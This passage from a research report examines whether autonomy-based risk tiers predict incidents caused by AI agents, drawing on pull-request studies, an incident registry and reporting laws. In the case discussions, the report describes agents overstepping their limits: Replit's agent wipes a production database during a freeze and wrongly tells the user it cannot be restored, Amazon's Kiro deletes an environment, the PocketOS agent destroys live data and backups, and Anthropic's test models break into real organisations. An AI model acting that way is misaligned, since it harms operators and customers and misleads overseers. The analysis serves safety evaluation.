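Outside Meta, most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani et al., 2026) and *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno et al., 2026) predict whether maintainers will merge a pull request, as Yu and colleagues do. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham et al., 2026) predicts which ones will take the most review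 effort. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) predicts whether anyone will later modify a file that the agent changed.

| | Outcome | Main features | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Merged | Agent, type of task, earlier pull requests in the repository | 0.74, or 0.64 on later pull requests |
| Pansuriya and colleagues | Merged | Length of title and description, repository, size of change | 0.68 |
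| Yoshioka and colleagues | Merged | Who submitted the pull request and who closed it | 0.96 |
| Dao and colleagues | High review effort | Size of change, types of file | 0.96 on later pull requests, 0.83 on new repositories |
| Rahman and colleagues | File later modified | File's size and recent changes | 0.78 |

The two highest figures are the least relevant to incidents. Yoshioka and colleagues get most of their accuracy from whether the submitter of a pull request also merged it, which multiplies the odds of merging by about 5,400 for agent-written pull requests. This is known only after the merge, so it can help explain outcomes but can't forecast them.

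Dao and colleagues measure effort by counting reviews and comments. Their model would let maintainers catch 69% of the most demanding pull requests by looking at a fifth of all pull requests, which is useful for planning. But a pull request can attract a long discussion and still be safe. The size of the change alone predicts effort with an AUC of 0.93 on later pull requests, but only 0.65 on new repositories.

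Pansuriya and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.958, which sounds excellent. Always guessing "merged" scores 0.957.

Rejection is also a poor measure of failure. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests from agents and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% had workflow problems, such as duplicating other work, and the rest had no visible explanation. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) similarly found that reviewers had abandoned 38% of 600 rejected pull requests, which was the most common pattern.

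*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) uses an outcome much closer to failure. The researchers followed 4,505 merged pull requests from agents for 30 days and looked for later pull requests that directly fixed something the original had introduced. Human annotators and a language model checked the matches. About 4.5% needed such a fix. Within the same repositories and period, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human-written pull requests.

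Pull requests that later needed a fix looked almost the same when they were merged as those that didn't. The clearest signal was the number of commits, and it appeared only when comparing pull requests within the same repository. A pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Many commits may mean that the agent struggled with the task. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues didn't test whether the number of commits could predict fixes in later data.

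Revert rates weakly suggest that autonomy could matter. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, within 90 days, people reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as human-written ones, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents' revert rates were statistically similar to the human rate. Rahman and colleagues describe Devin as an autonomous software engineer and the other four as supervised assistants. They also found that the assistants' code typically lasted longer than human code before anyone modified it, while Devin's lasted about as long as human code.

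An autonomy tier would predict this kind of difference, but the difference depends on one agent in the autonomous group. The categories describe how companies market the products, and nobody measured how closely people supervised each pull request. The date also matters, because among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, Devin's code also lasted longer than human code. Revert rates vary a lot between agents in other data too. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that people reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones, while OpenHands' revert rate was 34% higher than the human rate.

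### Scoring actions and track records instead

RADAR and the better pull request studies suggest scoring each action when the agent proposes it, and recording how earlier actions turned out, instead of tiering whole deployments. There are many more actions than deployments, and an action's content is fixed once the agent proposes it. In the PocketOS case, deleting a storage volume was dangerous whatever the agent's tier. A check on that command could have blocked the deletion even if the reviewer had thought the agent worked only in a staging environment.

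When incidents are rare, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 0.17% of diffs cause a serious failure, as in Meta's 2023 test, an average runbook has about an 84% chance of no serious failures in 100 diffs and about a 3% chance of none in 2,000. That is a good reason for Meta to require a minimum number of landed diffs.

The problem is worse for whole deployments. A deployment with a 20% chance of causing an incident within a year, ten times the base rate used earlier, would still have about a 96% chance of causing no incident in 60 days. Organisations therefore need to count more frequent events, such as reversed actions, near misses and proposals that a reviewer rejected. These events are noisier signals, as the work on rejected pull requests shows.

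The history of the system an agent works on may be as useful for predicting incidents as the agent's own history. Rahman and colleagues found that a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether someone would modify it than the code in it. When they predicted how soon someone would modify it, measures of the author's history ranked only fifth and sixth among eight features. A modification doesn't necessarily mean that the code failed, since only about a third of the commits that modified agents' code were bug fixes. But Meta's data on serious failures also suggest that the file's history is the better predictor. An organisation could apply this outside software by, for example, requiring approval for any change to a customer database that agents have damaged before.

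Scoring actions has its own weaknesses. An agent could leak a whole customer list through a thousand exports that each look harmless, so the score has to take earlier actions into account. An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying something else, and Zhao and colleagues note that logs from a system without refusals can't show how the agent would respond to one. Attackers can shape requests to get a low score. An agent's record loses much of its value when the model or tools change, so organisations would have to treat a major update partly as a new agent.

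The strongest argument for giving a new agent a tier before launch is that it has no record yet, but the tier doesn't have to predict incidents. Meta's runbooks need a record before RADAR will land their diffs without human review. Other organisations could likewise start every new agent under close supervision, then relax the supervision for particular kinds of action as evidence comes in. They would still need to judge severity in advance, because some actions could do so much damage that even a clean record wouldn't justify letting an agent take them alone.

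## What public incident records say about autonomy and harm

Most organisations have too few agent failures of their own to learn from, so they may look to public records. These records seem at first to support autonomy tiers. In the Agent Incident Registry, published in September 2026, 8% of the records about assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents.

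Most of that difference comes from how the events became public. Neither the registry nor the best-known individual cases can show whether more autonomous agents cause incidents more often. The cases do show how often the people in charge were wrong about what their agent could access, which is useful for assessing tiers.

### How the registry works

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, legal records and news reports. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They required each record to have a retrievable source and a supporting word-for-word quotation. A flaw that never harmed anyone counts as one record, the same as an attack with thousands of victims.

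One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked all of them. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people labeling independently would agree. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

The figures on autonomy cover the 336 records in which a generative AI system, such as one built on a language model, took the action itself. In the other records, the AI was only a target, a person acted on its output, or the system was a physical machine running on another kind of AI. Kumar and colleagues sort the 336 into four groups:

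- Assistants act within an exchange that a user has started.
- Approval-gated agents need someone to confirm a consequential action.
- Semi-autonomous agents take several consequential actions within a task that someone has delegated.
- Fully autonomous agents keep acting without anyone checking at the time.

### Where the 8% and the 54% come from

The registry also records how each event became public. The table shows how many records in each group involved real harm.

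| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in real use | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
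| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Nearly all the events in the first two rows caused harm, and almost none in the next two did. The groups differ mainly in what share of their records falls in each row. The first two rows hold 8% of the records about assistants, 8% for approval-gated agents, 31% for semi-autonomous agents and 56% for fully autonomous agents, which is very close to the share of each group's records that involved harm. Within those two rows, harm was about equally common for assistants (6 of 7 records) and fully autonomous agents (30 of 33).

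The low figure for assistants mostly reflects how many flaws researchers have found and published in them. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Excluding them would raise the overall share of records with harm from 24% to 31% without any change in how dangerous the agents are.

Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares as if every group had the same mix of routes as the full catalogue of 487 records. The steep rise disappears after this adjustment, with shares of 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated agents, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous agents. The approval-gated group has only three records in the first two categories, and changing the outcome of one of them could roughly halve its 41% share.

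The adjusted figures don't show that autonomy is harmless. A failure in real use usually becomes news because it hurt someone, so comparing the groups within that category mostly compares harmful incidents with other harmful incidents, which would hide any real effect of autonomy. Kumar and colleagues warn that the adjustment does not identify causes.

The registry also has no count of deployments, so nobody can turn its records into incident rates. It has 32 records of harmful incidents for fully autonomous agents and 7 for assistants, but either group could have the higher rate. If those records came from 1,000 autonomous deployments and 100,000 assistants, the rates would be 3.2% and 0.007%, and autonomy would look like an excellent predictor. If they came from 100,000 autonomous deployments and 10,000 assistants, the rates would be 0.03% and 0.07%, and assistants would look worse.

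### What the records leave out

Permission-based tiers depend on which tools an agent can use and what it can do with them. Tool access is unknown for all 487 records in the registry. Information on agents' authority and the reversibility of their actions is too patchy to analyse, and for 390 records the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked. Researchers therefore couldn't use the registry to calculate CBRA's permission score or ARC's reversibility score, let alone test them.

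The autonomy labels have a different problem, because they describe what the agent did during the event. Suppose a company sets up an agent to ask for approval, but the approval step fails and the agent deletes a database. Under the registry's rules, that agent would probably be labeled semi-autonomous, since nobody approved the commands. The company would have listed it as approval-gated on its form. If this happens often, failures of approval-gated agents will be counted in the higher autonomy groups, and autonomy will seem to predict harm better than any label assigned before deployment could.

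Two broader databases record even less about access, and neither requires an entry on what the agent had permission to do. The AI Incident Database groups press reports by event and names the parties that allegedly built the system, used it or were harmed. One of its optional coding schemes includes a judgement about autonomy. The OECD's monitor collects news automatically and adds AI-generated summaries and labels for details such as industry and type of harm.

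### Four cases, seen from before the event

Details of individual cases can partly fill this gap. In each of the four cases below, someone misunderstood the agent's access or environment.

| Case | What people believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A freeze prevented changes | The agent could still change the live database |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | An engineer had limited permissions | The permissions were broader than expected |
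| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token could only manage web domains | It could delete live data, and the backups too |
| Anthropic's security tests, disclosed in 2026 | The models were in a sealed simulation | They were on the open internet |

Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it wiped a database covering more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which seems to have been an instruction to the agent rather than a technical block. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent in development should never have been able to delete production data, and the company began automatically separating development and production databases.

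A reviewer who believed the freeze would hold would have seen an experiment in which the agent couldn't change anything, which fits a low or medium tier. Checking whether the agent could write to the live database would have given the reviewer good reason to choose the high tier.

Even the amount of harm is hard to determine from public records. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) nonetheless describes the loss as permanent.

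**Kiro.** In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending was down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report.

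Amazon disputes this. It blames a misconfigured role and says any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It says it received no customer enquiries about the interruption, and denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected its cloud business. In comments The Decoder quotes, Amazon adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

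Kiro was supposed to require approval for its actions, and the engineer using it was supposed to have limited access, so a reviewer could reasonably have put it in the medium tier. Amazon's account implies that this description would have been wrong. The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but either way, a tier based on the expected permissions would have understated the danger.

Public databases are poor at recording disputes like this. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives both accounts, but its automated classification names AI as the main cause. It also lists the spending tracker that went down as one of the AI systems involved. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* counts at least two outages and describes the agent's autonomous actions as central. Someone counting incidents by autonomy would get a different total depending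 on which account they believed.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Its statement doesn't include how many changes people made with and without AI, or how many of each went wrong, so readers can't use it to compare the error rates.

In the PocketOS incident, the token was only one of the mistakes about access. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so the agent deleted both at once. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. A reviewer who asked whether the company had backups would have heard "yes" and might have scored a deletion as reversible.

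In the earlier scoring, this agent's CBRA total was 12 under the mistaken description and 81 with its actual access. Crane stresses that he was using a flagship model with explicit safety rules in the project's settings, but neither fact would have corrected the score of 12.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Crane also posted his account before Railway recovered the data, so a severity rating based on the post alone would have been too high.

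Anthropic tests how well its models can hack by giving them fictional targets to attack. In four incidents, models broke into the systems of real organisations instead. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor the outside firm that built the tests knew about the connection.

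Anthropic acknowledges that a test environment with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". CBRA could easily have rated it low-risk too, because low scores on the other factors would have offset the highest autonomy score. ARC's stricter rule would have put these models in the high tier, since they worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time without human input.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. Within weeks, in a fuller assessment that September, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their task recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about what a model believed based on what it had written. Anthropic still thinks that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents.

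Unusually, the number of runs reviewed is known for this case. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had attacked real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. That review missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident was later found among them. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Because the 141,006 runs were all security tests, the rate can't be compared with the rate for agents in a lower tier.

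The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic looked for the intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Without that search, they would probably have stayed out of the public record, whatever the models' tier.

### Recent reports that turned out differently

Public records can also include agent incidents that never happened. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of a reality show after the production company gave it access to a server. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covered the claim and a first denial from the broadcaster, TV4. TV4 ruled out an agent acting independently but did not rule out that AI had played some part.

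Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 investigated its own show, so the finding may not be final. Still, anyone who had coded the event from the first report would have recorded a costly failure by an agent with broad access.

The outages that hit US banks and the National Security Agency in November 2026 are harder to classify. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, reports that people from the banks and the agency blamed hurried updates meant to fix security flaws that AI had found. The updates overwhelmed the organisations' systems. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, also links some of the outages to these fixes.

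On this account, AI contributed to the outages, but no agent took the action that caused them, so they provide no evidence about any agent's tier. Kumar and colleagues' labels for the AI's role would separate such events from agent failures, but someone who read only Tangermann's headline would probably count them together.

### Why incident cases can't validate a tier

With the facts now known, all four deployments appear to belong in the high tier, but this is weak evidence that tiers predict incidents. If the high tier held 72% of deployments, as it could under ARC's rule, four deployments chosen at random would all be high-tier about 27% of the time. These tiers also rely on facts that people learned from the incidents, and reviewers would probably have assigned lower tiers beforehand.

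Cases chosen because they ended in an incident also say nothing about precision, which depends on the base rate and the size of the high tier:

precision = recall × base rate / share of deployments in the high tier

If 2% of deployments caused incidents and the high tier included all of them (perfect recall), the tier's precision would be 10% if it held 20% of deployments, but under 3% if it held 72%. A collection of incidents isn't enough to determine the base rate or the size of the high tier. It isn't enough to establish recall either, because the famous cases are a small and unusual sample of all incidents.

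The same caution applies to the gap between declared and actual access, which appears in all four cases and is a plausible cause of incidents. Crane writes that every Railway token had the same sweeping permissions. If so, many other customers had the same gap, and public reports don't show how many of them gave an agent access to a token and had no trouble. To find out how much the gap raises the risk, researchers would also need to look for it in deployments that had no incidents.

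### What the cases are good for

A single incident can show that a failure is possible. After the PocketOS incident, a reviewer can't assume that an agent working in a staging environment is unable to reach live data. That is enough reason to check an agent's credentials, even without knowing how often the check would prevent an incident. Replit also responded to a single event when it separated its databases, as did Amazon when it began requiring a colleague to review access to live systems.

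Past cases can also help people think of risks they would otherwise miss. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that matches a new AI product with relevant incidents from a collection of 2,034. In a user study, the 21 participants considered a broader range of risks when using the tool and relied more on evidence from incidents. A language model rated the tool's matches above those of a simpler method in 86% of comparisons. These comparisons tested whether the matches seem relevant. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether the products went on to have similar incidents, so the tool's ratings of likelihood are still guesses.

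Kumar and colleagues intend their registry mainly for designing better tests. They compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. The Replit, Kiro and PocketOS incidents also involved no attacker, so an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still make the same kind of mistake.

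Anthropic built tests from its own incidents after its usual pre-release checks gave no warning of such serious behaviour. In a simulated version of one security exercise, the model from the most worrying incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the harmful action only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means for real use.

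## The outcome data a validation would need

Public records leave out the agents that never caused trouble, so a proper test of risk tiers needs data from the organisations that run agents. The dataset would be fairly simple, listing every agent an organisation approved, its original tier, how much people used the agent, how it changed and what went wrong.

The main obstacle is that few organisations are likely to have enough incidents. Even if high-tier agents cause three times as many incidents as low-tier ones, researchers would need about 30 incidents to detect the difference reliably. New incident reporting laws won't provide the missing data, because they mostly cover catastrophes or particular uses of AI.

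### What to record

| Field | What to record | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Every deployment | All approved agents, including ones the organisation later shut down | Studying only failures, which can't give an incident rate |
| Original tier | The tier and its component scores, frozen at approval | Raising a tier after an incident and then counting the incident as a correct prediction |
| Permissions | What the agent's credentials allow, and what the reviewer believed | Blaming the scoring rule for a mistaken description |
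| Exposure | Time in use, tasks and actions | Confusing a busy agent with a dangerous one |
| Changes | The date of each change to the model, tools, permissions or software framework | Judging the original tier by the behaviour of what is now a different agent |
| Incidents and near misses | When the event began, when any harm occurred, the loss and the cause | Treating a wrong refund and a lost database as equal |
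| Discovery | How people found out about each event | Mistaking close monitoring for frequent failure |
| Oversight | Approvals, rejections and blocked actions, as they happen | Mistaking a well-supervised agent for a safe one |

A validation needs a frozen record of each agent's original tier because people tend to raise the tier after an agent fails. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, the high tier held 8 of the 20 that caused incidents, a recall of 40%. If the organisation later moved six of the other 12 into the high tier and kept only the current tiers, the recall calculated from its records would be 70%.

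Researchers could use the component scores to test other rules on the same deployments. They could check whether CBRA's multiplication predicts incidents better than ARC's highest-score rule, or whether a single question about write access predicts them as well as either rule.

Even listing every deployment is hard. Hsu and colleagues write that many financial institutions struggle to say, in consistent terms, which agents they have in production. If an organisation deletes failed agents from its inventory, the remaining ones will look safer than the original group was.

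Recording both the believed and the actual permissions lets researchers calculate each tier twice. If only the tiers based on actual permissions predict incidents, the organisation needs better access checks rather than a new formula. Hsu and colleagues would also label each entry by its source, such as a measurement, the running configuration, a signed document or the owner's word. These labels would help because the owner's word would have been wrong at PocketOS.

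Hsu and colleagues list changes that should normally void an earlier assessment, including a new area of use, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and a model update that could alter tested behaviour. In a validation dataset, each of these changes should start a new record that keeps the original tier for comparison. An organisation could catch some unannounced model updates by running the same test tasks every month.

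Outcome data needs to include when the harm occurred, a detail that is easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues show that without it, we can't use a log to tell whether stopping the agent earlier would have prevented the harm. For example, an agent might send customer records to the wrong person and then try to delete a folder. A stricter check that stopped the agent at the deletion would be too late to protect the records, but we couldn't tell that from a log that records only that the run caused harm. Collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

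Losses are often missing too. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis of public incidents because too few records included them. An organisation can usually estimate its own losses. Whoever judges the severity and cause of an incident shouldn't know the agent's tier, because they may look harder for serious harm if the tier marks the agent as dangerous. If several agents contributed to an incident, the record should name all of them.

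Monitoring some tiers more closely than others can also distort the comparison between them. ARC, for instance, requires continuous monitoring only for high-tier agents. If both tiers had the same true incident rate, but the organisation noticed every high-tier incident and only half of the low-tier ones, the high tier's recorded rate would be twice as high. Checking a random sample of low-tier logs would give some idea of how many incidents the organisation is missing.

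Researchers need to record oversight continually because it can change a lot after a deployment is approved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they hadn't necessarily stopped paying attention. But a tiering form that lists manual approval as a safeguard could be right at launch and wrong a few months later. Researchers need both a record of actual oversight and a suitable study design to separate a tier's accuracy from the effect of oversight.

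### Counting deployments, months, tasks or actions

The simplest unit to count is the deployment, because the reviewer assigns a tier to each one. But counting deployments gives an agent that ran for two weeks the same weight as one that ran all year, and it hides any changes to a deployment over time.

Keeping one record per deployment-month, meaning one deployment in use for one month, deals with both problems. If an agent gets a payment tool in June, its May and July records can list different permissions. But these records can make the dataset seem larger than it is. A thousand deployments produce 12,000 deployment-months in a year, even if they cause only 20 incidents to learn from. Records of the same agent in different months also tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent will overstate the certainty of the results.

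Tasks are closer to what people want from an agent, and a rate per task makes it easier to compare heavily and lightly used agents. But tasks vary enormously in size. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A turn isn't quite a task, but both vary widely in size.

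Actions are the most numerous unit for calculating incident rates and the easiest for software to count. Rates per action are useful for deciding whether to let an agent take a particular step, but they can mislead about whole deployments. If, in one year, a coding agent makes 100,000 edits and a finance agent makes 500 payments, and each agent causes one incident, the finance agent's rate per action is 200 times higher, but the rate per deployment is the same.

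Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls (individual uses of a tool by an agent) has this problem. Anthropic sampled tool calls rather than deployments, so the data overrepresent agents that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents. It estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. Counting irreversible actions may therefore measure exposure better than counting all actions, most of which have little chance of causing lasting harm.

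The deployment-month is probably the best unit for testing tiers, with the number of tasks, actions and irreversible actions recorded for each one. Researchers could then calculate several incident rates from the same data and check whether the high tier has a higher rate on every measure.

It isn't always clear what counts as one deployment, though. According to Hsu and colleagues, the bank BNY says that 20,000 of its staff build agents on a shared internal platform with over 125 AI use cases in operation. The bank might have 125 deployments or many thousands, depending on whether a researcher counts use cases or individual agents. At the payments company Stripe, one agent service connects to more than a thousand skills and tools, and teams keep creating and modifying their own agents on top of it.

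Agents on a shared platform can also fail together. If the platform issues credentials that are too broad, every agent built from the same template gets them. Hsu and colleagues propose assessing the platform itself and linking each agent's profile to that assessment. A validation dataset needs the same link so that researchers don't count one platform fault as many independent failures.

### How many deployments it would take

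Suppose 1% of low-tier deployments and 3% of high-tier ones cause an incident each year. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of finding one when none exists (the 5% level). The approximate number of deployments they need in each tier is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The table gives results for three pairs of rates.

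| Yearly incident rates | Deployments needed per tier | Expected incidents in both tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | about 770 | about 31 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | about 70 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | about 7,800 | about 31 |

The number of incidents matters more than the number of deployments. If the high tier has three times the incident rate of the low tier, researchers need about 31 incidents to detect the difference, whether the rates are 1% and 3% or 0.1% and 0.3%. Following half as many deployments for twice as long would work about as well, provided that the agents don't change much.

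These figures assume that each tier has the same number of deployments. If only a fifth of deployments are in the high tier, distinguishing a 1% incident rate from a 3% rate takes around 2,100 deployments in total, instead of 1,540.

They also hold only if deployments fail independently, which is unlikely when agents share a platform or a model. A standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of deployments in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With 20 deployments per platform and a correlation of just 0.05, the required sample nearly doubles, to about 1,500 per tier.

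A study large enough to detect a difference might still be too small to measure how well the tiers work. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments and 20 incidents, recall was 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. The AUC of 0.60 has an interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.71, so the tiers could be no better than guessing or about as good as Meta's older change risk model. With 100 incidents and the same proportions, the AUC interval would narrow to about 0.55 to 0.65.

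Comparing tiers with a simple rule, such as reviewing every agent that can write to a production database, is harder still. If both methods flag the same number of deployments, only the incidents that one catches and the other misses help show which is better. If the tiers catch five incidents that the rule misses, and the rule catches three that the tiers miss, that is weak evidence for the tiers. Were the two methods equally good, the tiers would catch at least five of these eight about 36% of the time.

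If 1% of deployments cause an incident each year, there is still about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that 300 deployments will have no incidents in a year. No incidents in 300 deployment-years is therefore consistent with a true rate of about 1%. To show that its low-tier rate is below 0.1%, an organisation would need about 3,000 deployment-years without an incident. Tiers based only on severity may need even more data, because the largest losses are the rarest.

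### Near misses as a substitute

Near misses are appealing because they should be much more common than incidents. If 10% of low-tier deployments and 30% of high-tier ones had a near miss each year, a study would need only about 60 deployments per tier to detect the difference.

The number of near misses depends on how well people supervise the agent. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 harmful actions a year. The first needs approval, and its reviewer stops 95 of them, so it has 95 near misses and 5 incidents. The second acts alone and avoids harm by luck 10 times, so it has 10 near misses and 90 incidents. Near-miss counts would make the first agent look almost ten times as dangerous, even though it causes one eighteenth as many incidents.

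Adding near misses and incidents gives 100 for both agents, which correctly shows that they make the same number of dangerous errors. This works only if the organisation records both kinds of event equally well. That is unlikely, because a reviewer's rejection leaves a record, but an unsupervised agent's error may go unnoticed if it happens to cause no harm.

Voluntary reporting adds another problem, because a team that reports conscientiously will seem to have worse agents. Kumar and colleagues note that, according to NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system, its reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen or to establish a stable trend. Such reports can still help people find hazards, but that is different from testing whether a tier predicts incidents.

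Near misses are more useful when software detects them the same way for every tier. For instance, an organisation could run the same check on every agent's commands and count each attempt to delete production data. Someone would still need to confirm that the blocked commands would have caused harm, since reviewers also reject actions for being redundant or badly timed.

The organisation would also have to check that near misses rise and fall in proportion to incidents. If the low tier has 10 near misses per incident and the high tier has 100, comparing near misses will exaggerate the difference between the tiers. Checking the ratio requires some incidents, so using near misses can make a study smaller but can't replace incident data entirely.

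### What the reporting laws cover

Three laws require, or will require, some companies to report AI incidents to a government. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| Who reports | Developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations | The same, if the models have a link to New York | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
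| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It must involve one of the following:

- death or injury from someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights without permission
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain dangerous uses or behaviour
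- death or injury from a loss of control over the model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

None of the four cases in the previous section appears to qualify. The PocketOS deletion, for instance, disrupted a company and its customers, but there were no reports of injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion.

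The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Both laws give developers with more than $500 million in revenue extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Smaller developers of models above the computing threshold still have to report incidents.

Ordinary businesses that use agents don't have to report incidents under these state laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm analysis, says that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, deploy or build on other developers' models. Members of the public can also submit reports in both states, but only about critical safety incidents.

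A report in either California or New York must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither law requires the developer to disclose the agent's permissions, its risk tier or how much people used it. The individual reports are exempt from public records laws. The states will publish anonymised summaries every year, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York, but researchers won't be able to link them to particular deployments.

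The EU AI Act is closer to what a validation needs, because it covers less extreme harm. Its *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include serious harm to a person's health or to property. The law firm Jones Walker puts the deadlines at 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

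"High-risk" in the EU Act mostly refers to particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, not to a company's own tiers. An agent that screens job applicants could be covered, while a coding agent like the one at PocketOS normally wouldn't be. The reports could therefore include some failures of ordinary agents, but nearly all would come from one legal category, making tiers hard to compare.

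It is also uncertain how much providers will have to report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the EU AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in November 2026 that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

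Even perfect compliance with all three laws wouldn't produce incident rates, because companies don't file reports about agents that cause no incidents. Reporting rules can also skew the data. Kumar and colleagues cite a public database of data breaches whose maintainers warn that legal requirements affect which breaches it contains.

### Insurers and company logs

Insurers have a practical reason to collect better data, because they need to know how many customers they cover, what those customers told them beforehand and how much was later paid out in claims. Zhao and colleagues say insurers need a stated loss, along with evidence and a measure of uncertainty, before an agent acts. No insurer appears to have published claims for agent deployments alongside earlier risk ratings.

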